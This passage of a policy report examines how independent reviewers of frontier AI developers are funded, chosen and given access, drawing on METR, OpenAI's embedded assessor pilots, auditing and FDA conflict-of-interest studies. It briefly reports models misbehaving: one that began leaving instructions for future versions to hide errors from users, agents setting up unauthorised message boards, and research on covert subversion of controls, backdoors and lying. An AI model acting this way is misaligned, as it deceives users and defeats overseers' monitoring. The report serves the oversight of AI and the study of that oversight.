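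Accenture has similar ties to Anthropic's main rival. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Working with both may make Accenture less likely to favour either, but it also gives the firm a commercial interest in businesses trusting frontier AI in general. Pooled or government funding for the reviews would not remove that interest, because Accenture would still have its consulting business.

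METR comes much closer to meeting the letter's conditions. It relies on donations rather than fees from AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This is stricter than a policy Barnes described in a fundraising post, under which METR would accept money from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding.

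METR's free use of developers' models is a harder case. METR says the amount is significant and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The letter does not clearly cover this free use, because METR is not selling anything and no developer has made access conditional on a finding. But a developer could withdraw access, and METR would then have to find money to replace it. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, also object to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. That objection is partly about who sits on the panel.

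METR has little money for the work it is taking on. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written summary in a grants database, lists METR's 2025 revenue as $13.6 million and its operating budget as $8.2 million. If those figures are right, Anthropic's planned average annual spending over five years under the Accenture agreement is more than 20 times METR's operating budget.

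The letter's conditions on money have a large gap, because they let the developer choose the reviewer and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. Many auditors under Gujarat's old system could have met the same conditions on paper. AEF-1, the voluntary evaluation standard, has the same gap, judging by how SecureBio, which helped write the standard, applies its section on conflicts of interest. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a review and takes no money for other reviews. It discloses which arrangement applies, refuses funding that depends on results, and lets no developer control its work. These rules are sensible, but a developer that dislikes a SecureBio report can still hire a different reviewer next time.

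A legal duty to undergo a review might not solve the problem either. Illinois's SB 315, as GovAI quotes it, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. That wording appears to leave the hiring to the developer.

### Comparing the alternatives

The table shows how far each remedy would relieve the pressures on a reviewer, assuming that the remedy works as intended.

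| Remedy | Repeat business | Fear of losing access | Side contracts | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee, developer chooses | No | No | No | No |
| Cap on revenue from one client | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Ban on other business | No | No | Yes | No |
| Pooled levy, developer chooses | No | No | No | No |
| Third party chooses, developer pays a fixed fee | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
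| Pooled levy, fund chooses | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Philanthropy, developer chooses | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Government pays and chooses | Yes | Only with legal powers | No | Yes |

A fixed fee prevents only the crudest abuse, paying reviewers more for a favorable result. It can also tempt reviewers to do as little as possible, since a careless review earns the same fee. Duflo and colleagues expected auditors to take higher pay without improving their work unless someone was checking it.

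Revenue caps are meant to ensure that a reviewer can afford to lose any one client. A reviewer that earned all its income from frontier AI developers would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its revenue, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Only five AI developers signed the White House accord, so a small specialist would exceed the cap. Accenture, which has clients in many industries, would probably meet it easily despite its joint business with Anthropic. A cap also does little to protect the independence of an individual reviewer whose career depends on one account.

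Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would have been between $10 million and $50 million per company. Even the lower figure is more than METR's reported budget for 2025 and would pay for several reviews at AAL-2. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the reviewers, and move them to a different company after a set period.

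The weak point of such a fund is its dependence on the companies. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. Contributors that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying unless the law required them to continue. They also share an interest in gentle reviews, so letting them govern the fund would replace one developer's influence with the whole industry's. And if a single fund hired every reviewer, all of them would need to please it. That would concentrate oversight in one entity, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a few.

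Having a third party assign reviewers directly addresses the problem of developers shopping for lenient ones, and it can work even if the developer pays. The main difficulty is that a developer may refuse to admit a team it did not choose, especially if it fears leaks. The assigning body could let the developer object to a reviewer on specific grounds, such as a recent job with a competitor, and publish the number of objections. Developers would probably still use some objections to avoid strict reviewers, but readers could see when a company had objected unusually often.

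Philanthropy has freed METR from relying on developers' fees, but Koivula and Tlaie call this kind of support unpredictable and insufficient. Barnes has said that fundraising limits METR's hiring at a time when AI companies offer very high pay. Donors can also introduce their own bias, because someone who gives money expecting AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. A developer can reasonably worry about that, although METR's range of donors reduces the influence of any one of them. Charitable funding still leaves the developer free to decide whether to invite the reviewer at all.

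Government funding could be larger and steadier, and a government can give itself the legal power to demand access. But government funding also exposes reviewers to political influence, which Brundage and colleagues want them to be free from as well. A government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign rivals, or may buy AI systems from the companies under review. Or it may be in a dispute with one of those companies and welcome a damaging report. Having several independent funders would reduce these risks but require more administration.

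The best arrangement on this evidence is probably a compulsory levy, with a body outside the industry choosing reviewers for terms of several years at a fixed fee. That body would exclude firms that do other significant business with frontier developers, and would pay a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The exclusion would shrink an already small pool of reviewers, and losing the large consultancies might make it impossible to review every developer at first. The levy needs legislation, but Anthropic and OpenAI could hand the choice of reviewer to an outside body by contract now, even while they continue to pay for some of the work themselves.

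## Who should sit on the panel?

Even if a body outside the industry picked the reviewers, it would have to choose from a small field, and most people who understand frontier AI well have some connection to the companies that build it. Excluding them all would leave the panel knowing too little to find much, but few readers would believe a reassuring report if the body admitted them all. It would therefore have to judge which connections are likely to bias a finding, a problem that American drug regulators have been studying since at least 1991.

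### The expertise a panel needs

Brundage and colleagues set deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the minimum, and add specialists for particular hazards such as biological weapons. In practice, a panel needs at least six kinds of member.

A model evaluator tests what the system can do and judges whether the developer's own tests gave the model enough tools and time. An alignment researcher looks for signs that the model pursues goals its developer did not intend, or behaves well only when it recognises a test. A security specialist assesses whether an outsider could steal the model or the model could escape the systems meant to contain it. A biologist judges whether an alarming answer would actually help someone make a pathogen, since a layperson cannot tell a dangerous protocol from a textbook one. Chemists or nuclear specialists do the same in their fields.

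The panel also needs members who can examine the company itself. A specialist in organisational safety, perhaps from aviation or nuclear power, reads incident records and interviews staff to learn whether they still follow written procedures when a launch is running late. A lawyer compares the company's conduct with its legal duties and public promises, and negotiates the terms on which the panel works.

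No existing review organisation covers all of this. According to ITPro, OpenAI divided the work among four assessors. Apollo Research examines whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, analyses them during training. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these assignments covers biology or how managers make decisions. Anthropic does use biologists, but they see much less of the company than METR does. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company has three tiers of outside evaluator, with SecureBio doing narrow biosafety reviews in the lowest and METR alone in the highest.

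Brundage and colleagues propose filling such gaps with subcontractors, with a lead reviewer taking responsibility for the whole report. In their example, one security team may check for theft and another for attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data. Unless someone reads both teams' findings, a weakness that neither team covers may go unnoticed.

### How expertise comes to be acknowledged

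Publications are the easiest evidence of expertise to check, but much of the best work on frontier AI stays inside the company that did it. Publications are also a better guide to research ability than to reviewing skill. Someone who writes excellent papers on testing models may never have had to get documents from a reluctant manager, which a reviewer may need to do.

A candidate's findings from past reviews are more direct evidence of how well they would do the job. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also argued that the survey was poor evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Readers can judge criticism this specific for themselves. But only people who have already been given access by developers can build such a record,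 and it leaves out any flaws they missed.

Peer nominations are useful because peers know things that a list of publications doesn't show, such as who works carefully. But in a field this small, peers will also tend to nominate their friends. An open call reaches people outside those networks, though somebody still has to judge the applicants, and experts with well-paid jobs may not apply.

The US National Academies, which convene expert committees to advise the government, let the public comment on proposed members. *Conflicts of interest among committee members* reports that each committee remains provisional until its members have discussed their conflicts, considered the comments and decided whether any expertise is missing. A committee on genetically engineered crops gained three members after public comments and two resignations. A review panel could easily copy this procedure, and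 it might reveal ties that a candidate forgot or preferred not to mention.

Accreditation would probably help lay readers most, because a certificate is easy to understand. Brundage and colleagues recommend a programme with graded certificates and endorsements for each specialty. But an exam can only test methods that examiners already know, and methods in frontier AI go out of date quickly. A certificate is also poor evidence of honesty. Many of Gujarat's pollution auditors invented their readings even though they were certified.

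A record of findings probably deserves the most weight, but a body that relied on it alone would keep appointing the same few people.

### Why the best-informed people have ties

METR shows how closely expertise and ties to AI companies go together, because some of its people know where to look for problems partly from having worked at those companies. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that its staff include people who have worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR began as a team within a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI.

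More money will not quickly produce a separate pool of experts. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised $71 million in six months, about five times its reported revenue for 2025. Yet Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Many former employees also own shares in the company they left. Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so a former employee who had kept 0.001% of the company would have held shares worth about $9.7 million. If a harsh report reduced the company's value by 1%, that person would lose about $97,000. Selling the shares would remove this conflict of interest, but Brundage and colleagues point out that many frontier developers are private companies, whose former staff may struggle to sell quickly.

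A panel can require members to disclose shares, job offers and negotiations, but not the hope of a future job.

### Evidence from drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts, many of them academic physicians, to vote on questions such as whether it should approve a new drug. Like members of a review panel, these experts judge the product of one company, called the sponsor, and some have been paid by the sponsor or its rivals.

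Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties with two groups, those tied only to the sponsor and those tied to both the sponsor and its competitors. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between money and votes, but The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) attributes Pham-Kanter's different result to a much larger dataset.

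The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) puts the chance of siding with the sponsor at 52% for committee members as a whole, 63% for those tied only to the sponsor, and 84% for those who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Compared with members without ties, the odds of a vote for the sponsor (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor and 4.97 times as high for those who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor. For members with ties to both sides, the ratio was 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

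The figures are too imprecise to show that ties to several companies cancel out. Based on the published p-values (which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result), the true ratio for members with ties to both sides could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.75, a range that includes the 1.49 for exclusive ties. The advisory board figure is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 15, though even 1.6 would be a worrying bias.

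Ties to several companies are less reassuring when all the companies want the same answer, though they may be harmless when the question is whether one company's drug beats a rival's. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* describes a panel on chronic lung disease on which 11 of the 12 members had ties to each of three companies with drugs for the condition. They had no obvious reason to favour one company over another, but all three companies could gain from a broader definition of the disease. An AI consultant who works for every large developer is in the same position when the question is whether frontier AI is safe enough to sell.

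The drug studies also cannot show that ties caused the votes, because ties were not assigned at random, the way Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors in Gujarat. A company may invite physicians who already think well of its products. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that advisers with industry ties published more and won more research grants. In their voting model, advisers with ties were both more inclined to vote yes and more skilled, and removing the ties changed the votes only slightly.

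Excluding experts with conflicts can also backfire. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that after an act of Congress effectively shut such members out of the FDA's drug committees, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up. Less expert members may have been more willing to accept the sponsor's account. The study also found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval.

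These studies support a strict rule against close, exclusive ties, such as a seat on the developer's advisory board, and a more flexible rule for weaker ones. Pham-Kanter similarly told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike". But a panel should not let candidates decide which ties matter. The Incidental Economist describes a survey in which only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect their own judgement, while a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists.

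### Rules on shares, cooling-off and recusal

Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who leads a review from directly owning shares in the developer. Leaders would also have to disclose indirect holdings, such as a fund that owns the developer's shares. Everyone else on the review could keep their shares if they disclosed them. Cooling-off periods would apply to moves in both directions, and a public register would list reviewers' affiliations and financial stakes. Several of the group work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know the hiring problem firsthand but would also have to follow the rules.

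Brundage and colleagues propose addressing the shortage of experts by using a developer's recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. Someone who left last spring might explain how the training logs work, for instance, but would not write the conclusions. This keeps useful knowledge available while limiting the person's influence. However, a respectable leader could still put their name to a report that the subcontractor really wrote. Brundage and colleagues think this could happen under any set of rules, and suggest that lead reviewers sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

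One objection is that even these rules would leave too few qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues allow exceptions for this reason, provided the panel justifies and prominently discloses each one. The danger is real, since the drug committees did lose expertise, but that happened because conflicted members were shut out altogether. This proposal would bar them only from leading.

The proposal is probably too lenient in letting ordinary members of the review team hold shares in the developer, because one of them may still design the decisive test. Apollo Research is stricter with its own staff. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in an organisation to stay out of that organisation's evaluation entirely.

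According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, before the law tightened, the FDA used a two-part test to decide case by case whether an expert with a conflict of interest could serve. The interest had to be too small to be likely to affect the expert's integrity, and the need for the expert's services had to outweigh the conflict. A review panel could borrow this test, but the second part is open to abuse because an agency in a hurry can claim that any expert is essential. A panel that used the test should publish its reasons and the names of the other candidates it considered.

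The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", a member's prior conviction about the matter under review, as a separate problem from financial conflict. It is better to seat people who disagree and ask each of them, before testing starts, what result would change their mind. Barring everyone with strong opinions would exclude many of the people who have thought hardest about AI risk.

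### How three public panels choose their members

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the European Commission's AI Office to models that may pose a systemic risk. Experts apply through an open call and the Commission appoints them. In *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), a response to the draft rules, the advocacy group Future of Life Institute asked for a panel with knowledge of training methods, model evaluation, safety engineering, cybersecurity, ethics and the social sciences. It also asked for a new open call whenever a seat became vacant, since the knowledge of experts on a reserve list might be out of date.

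The group also wanted at least one member from every EU and EFTA country, which would have taken up 31 of the panel's 60 places. Giving half the places to national balance is workable on a panel that size but not on a team of seven, particularly if a country has nobody who has ever tested a frontier model.

The Act requires members' declarations of interest to be public. The Future of Life Institute proposed publishing them within two weeks and having them cover the circumstances of close family and any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising.

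Governments pick the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of research on advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A British government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A government that has nominated an adviser will find the report harder to dismiss, but nomination is weak evidence of skill because officials may choose someone for being reliable or well connected. The report's procedures allow it to record dissenting views, which gives members in the minority some protection.

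Member states appointed the UN's scientific panel on AI from the Secretary-General's shortlist. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's first report named its donors but gave no declarations of individual members' interests. They said readers therefore could not tell whether anyone had captured the panel, though they did not allege that anyone had. (Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.) An early draft of the UN resolution would have required experts to fully disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, but members can disclose interests to officials without the public seeing them.

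Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review declarations in confidence. Confidential declarations may be enough for a body that summarises published research, but a panel whose readers cannot check its evidence should publish them, as the medicines agency does.

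Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a compromise for the UN in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The committee writing the main report would exclude anyone with a current job or significant consulting income in industry or government, though former employees could serve. Under this committee, each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three with industry ties. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division between lead reviewers and subcontractors, but the UN proposal adds a fixed limit that outsiders can check.

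### The dispute over METR

David Sacks and others have objected to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Their objection is about personal relationships as much as donations. The Straits Times reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answer addresses direct payment, but it doesn't account for friendships or for support from investors who aren't executives.

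The evidence so far is weaker for the claim about investors than for the rest of the criticism. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a social media post by the writer Kevin Bass, who alleged that Anthropic shares donated by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the allegation. Moskovitz has said that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR's public list of supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the two organisations in the alleged chain, although the list is incomplete.

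Indirect ties of this sort still deserve attention. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has focused less on committee members whose advocacy groups receive money from drug companies than on its scientists' conflicts of interest. METR could settle much of the argument by publishing a complete list of its large donors and any substantial stakes they hold in frontier developers.

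The claim about staff is better founded because METR supplied the facts itself. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who generally have a conflict if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

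METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. An accountant would have to do more, but METR could close most of the gap by handling conflicts person by person. A researcher whose partner or housemate works at Anthropic can stay off the Anthropic review, and METR can rent a different office. Refusing to use METR at all would be excessive when recusal can mostly solve the problem. Even with recusals, a reviewer who was never close to anyone at Anthropic may hesitate to embarrass a colleague's friends there.

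### When the developer approves the reviewers

OpenAI chooses which organisations to invite, and Mother Jones reports that in many cases it also approves each member of the review teams and decides which employees they may speak to. Unlike a right to object on stated grounds, an unrestricted veto lets a developer remove people simply for being strict. Removing only a few could be enough to weaken the review.

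Suppose ten people are qualified for a team of three, and four of the ten are strict. If a neutral body draws the team at random, the team has an 83% chance of including at least one strict reviewer. If the developer first vetoes three of the four strict reviewers, the chance falls to 43%. The developer may not have to use the veto, because an organisation that expects objections will put forward people it thinks the developer will accept.

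A review is weakened in a similar way when the company controls who is interviewed, since even a strict reviewer learns less from employees the company has picked. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, which is a serious commitment of time. But OpenAI picks the staff the team can talk to. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk.

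### Filling seven seats

A hypothetical panel reviewing a single developer has two seats for model evaluators, one of whom will lead, and one each for alignment, security, biology, organisational safety and law. Ten people are available for these seven seats.

| Candidate | Field | Tie to the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model evaluation | Owns a stock market fund that includes its shares | Seat as leader |
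| B | Model evaluation | Left its staff four years ago and sold all shares | Seat |
| C | Alignment | Left five months ago with shares that cannot yet be sold | Restrict |
| D | Alignment | None, but has campaigned for a halt to frontier AI training | Seat |
| E | Security | Sits on its paid advisory board | Exclude |
| F | Security | Was paid to test one of its data centres last year | Seat, with recusal |
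| G | Biology | Earned $6,000 last year advising it and two competitors | Seat under a waiver |
| H | Organisational safety | None, but has never worked on AI | Seat |
| I | Law | Is negotiating for a job there | Exclude |
| J | Law | Has a brother on its security team | Seat, with recusal |

A's fund holds hundreds of companies, so a bad report on one of them would barely affect the fund's value. B knows the developer from the inside, has no remaining financial interest and is well past any likely cooling-off period. B may still have friends there, which is one reason to let A lead.

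C probably knows more about the developer's current training methods than anyone else on the list. But C holds shares in the developer that cannot be sold and still has friends who work there, so C should not vote or draft conclusions. The panel can hire C to explain how particular systems work, then check the explanation against the records.

E is excluded because a paid advisory role for a single company was the tie most strongly associated with favourable votes in Pham-Kanter's study. I is excluded because the developer could reward a gentle report within weeks. Recusing them would not help, since their interests extend to every question before the panel.

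F's tie concerns one data centre, where F would in effect be reviewing their own work. Another security specialist should examine that site, or the report should state that nobody did. J can advise on legal duties but should take no part in findings about the brother's team or in interviews with its members.

G is the hardest case. G passes both parts of the FDA's old test, because the panel has no other biologist and $6,000 is a small sum for a well-paid specialist. G should stop advising all three companies while on the panel, and the panel should publish the amounts G was paid. The panel should not assume that the two competitors' payments offset the developer's.

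H will need a few weeks to learn how AI development works, but can already recognise a company that ignores its own warnings. D has no financial stake but has strong opinions, so the developer will reasonably worry about D's fairness. To address this, D should write down in advance which results would count as reassuring, and B should check D's analysis.

Excluding anyone who had ever worked for the developer, sought a job there, taken its money or had a relative on its staff would leave only A, D and H, with nobody to cover security, biology or law. Requiring only disclosure would let all ten compete, and E and I could end up with votes. The rules used here fill every seat, but they would no longer work if the developer could veto candidates. It would probably veto D first, and the only other alignment researcher available is C, who still owns shares in the developer.

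## What must the panel examine, and how does it reach a finding?

A well-chosen panel can still miss a flaw if it asks for the wrong evidence. Reviewers can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas by asking it, but they can't learn that way whether managers ignored an engineer's warning about it before release. A panel should therefore list the claims it means to check, then work out what evidence it needs for each.

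### Five kinds of access

Query access lets reviewers send requests to a model and read its answers. Anyone can do this after release, but reviewers need to do it earlier and with a different version of the model. Suppose a developer claims that its new model lacks the knowledge to help a novice make a biological weapon. The public version would refuse to help whether or not it has that knowledge, so reviewers need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the safety filters switched off. Reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) also helps, because it may show that the model could have answered but withheld the answer.

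Reviewers need access to a model's internals, the numbers it computes between receiving a request and giving an answer, to check a claim that the model has no backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that questioning a model is an unreliable way to find backdoors. Reviewers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they may miss the trigger.

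Training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) help to explain how a model came to behave as it does. A developer may cite a test as evidence that its model accepts being shut down. John Steidley of the AI safety group Palisade Research, cited in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, argues that outsiders need this kind of material to tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. Checkpoints can also reveal when a problem began. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had started during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors from users.

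Internal documents include incident records, minutes of release decisions and staff messages. Some claims depend on these documents, and Apollo Research gives the example of a company's claim that its monitoring covers every place where it uses its models. To check this, reviewers would have to compare lists of the systems in use and the systems being monitored, then read how staff responded to alarms.

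Staff interviews matter because documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. If a developer claims that any employee can delay a launch on safety grounds, reviewers should talk privately to people who have tried. Interviews can also help reviewers decide where to look next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an example from an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. Almost all the records the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later, but several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

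### How much access is enough?

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the review. They divide model access into three grades. Black-box access only lets reviewers query the model. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets reviewers train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets reviewers inspect and alter everything inside the model. Information about the model also has three grades. For training data, the lowest might be a list of topics the developer left out, and the highest might be a full account of how the developer chose and filtered the data, with permission to search the data.

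Together, the two scales give three access levels. These describe what the developer provides, whereas the assurance levels introduced earlier grade how much confidence a review supports.

| Access level | Model access | Information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model much more capable than the last |
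| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

How much reviewers can learn from their access depends on how long they have. With three weeks or less, they can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. But a longer review takes up more of the developer's staff time for supervision, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the reviewers end up testing a version nobody will use.

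This scheme is for testing dangerous abilities, so it barely covers interviews or how managers make decisions. A panel that judges the whole company needs to cover both.

Besides access, reviewers may lack computing power or enough of a model's responses to study. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied each probe's depth of access to the model, the number of responses it received, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. The probes had three tasks. The first was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of fairness. The second was to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different one. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie.

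For swaps and lies, the score is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Seeing further inside the model | More responses | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a fairness gap | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10, except with small probes | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
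| Spotting swapped responses | Raised the score by about 0.19 in total, from 0.5 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Detecting lies | First visible layer added 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 with no view inside, 0.06 with one | Added 0.035 at most |

A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor measuring it mostly needs more outputs. A swapped response is a real response from the same model, so a probe that saw only the final prediction could do no better than chance, however much data it had.

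The results on lies are the most useful in a negotiation over access. A probe without access to the model's internals scored 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts. A probe with access to one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. A developer worried about its secrets could therefore provide most of the benefit by revealing only the layer closest to the output. But that shouldn't become a general rule, because the layer closest to the input also helped considerably in spotting swaps.

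Deep access can also make reviewers overconfident. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. Deeper access made the probes perform worse on some new kinds of lie, perhaps because they had learned quirks of their training examples. The experiments on fairness and swaps used tiny models with five inputs each. Their exact figures are unlikely to hold for frontier AI, but the reasons why different tasks need different evidence probably still apply.

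### What OpenAI's four assessors may see

OpenAI's November agreements gave its four assessors different questions and quite different access. The table draws on the assessors' announcements, press reports and the long extracts from OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz published. Those extracts do not include the duration of METR's or Goodfire's work.

| Assessor | Question | Length | Materials | Contact with staff |
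|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Four months | Relevant code and training data, records of reinforcement learning, checkpoints | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not given | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not given |
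| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training? | Not given | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo and Transluce have enough time by the EU code's standard. Six weeks is about 30 working days, though Transluce starts in early December and will lose some of them to the holidays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides its question into four: whether training rewards models for subverting the controls on them, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

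The materials suit the first two questions well. The third is harder to answer because the extracts mention "flagged behaviors", which are cases OpenAI's monitors have already caught. Apollo would also need unflagged records to learn what the monitors missed.

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, but its task is narrower. The two have only tentatively agreed on a further review of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is a review only in a loose sense. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little reason for confidence.

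Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators in September. This gap matters more than any one assessor's terms. Checking compliance would require internal documents and staff interviews, which the agreements restrict most.

Critics complain that this is not "employee-like access", and one of the assessors agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's rules on conversations are further from ordinary working life. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule is most likely to silence the people with the most to tell, such as an engineer whose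 manager has dismissed a safety concern. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they could make other employees more cautious.

OpenAI points to the lack of standards, promises deeper access later, and says that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce's announcement makes the promise of deeper access somewhat more credible, since it and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for setting the scope, resolving disputes and talking to employees, which other developers could adopt or improve.

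The lack of standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but it is a weaker defence because Altman had set a standard himself by promising employee-like access. METR had described in October what that would ideally involve. In a passage Mother Jones quotes, it asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still haggling over small improvements after Altman's promise, and getting no good answer.

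The limits on access may affect the findings as well as the principle. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale thought these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive conclusion.

### How a true finding can mislead

Readers can mistake an accurate report on one product for a verdict on the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error".

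Transluce's agreement with OpenAI creates an unusually clear risk that a public report will mislead by omitting bad results. Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. If they found that OpenAI's tests detect deception well in released models but badly in internal ones, the public report could include only the finding about released models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full report, but customers and legislators would not. The omission matters because an internal research model ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

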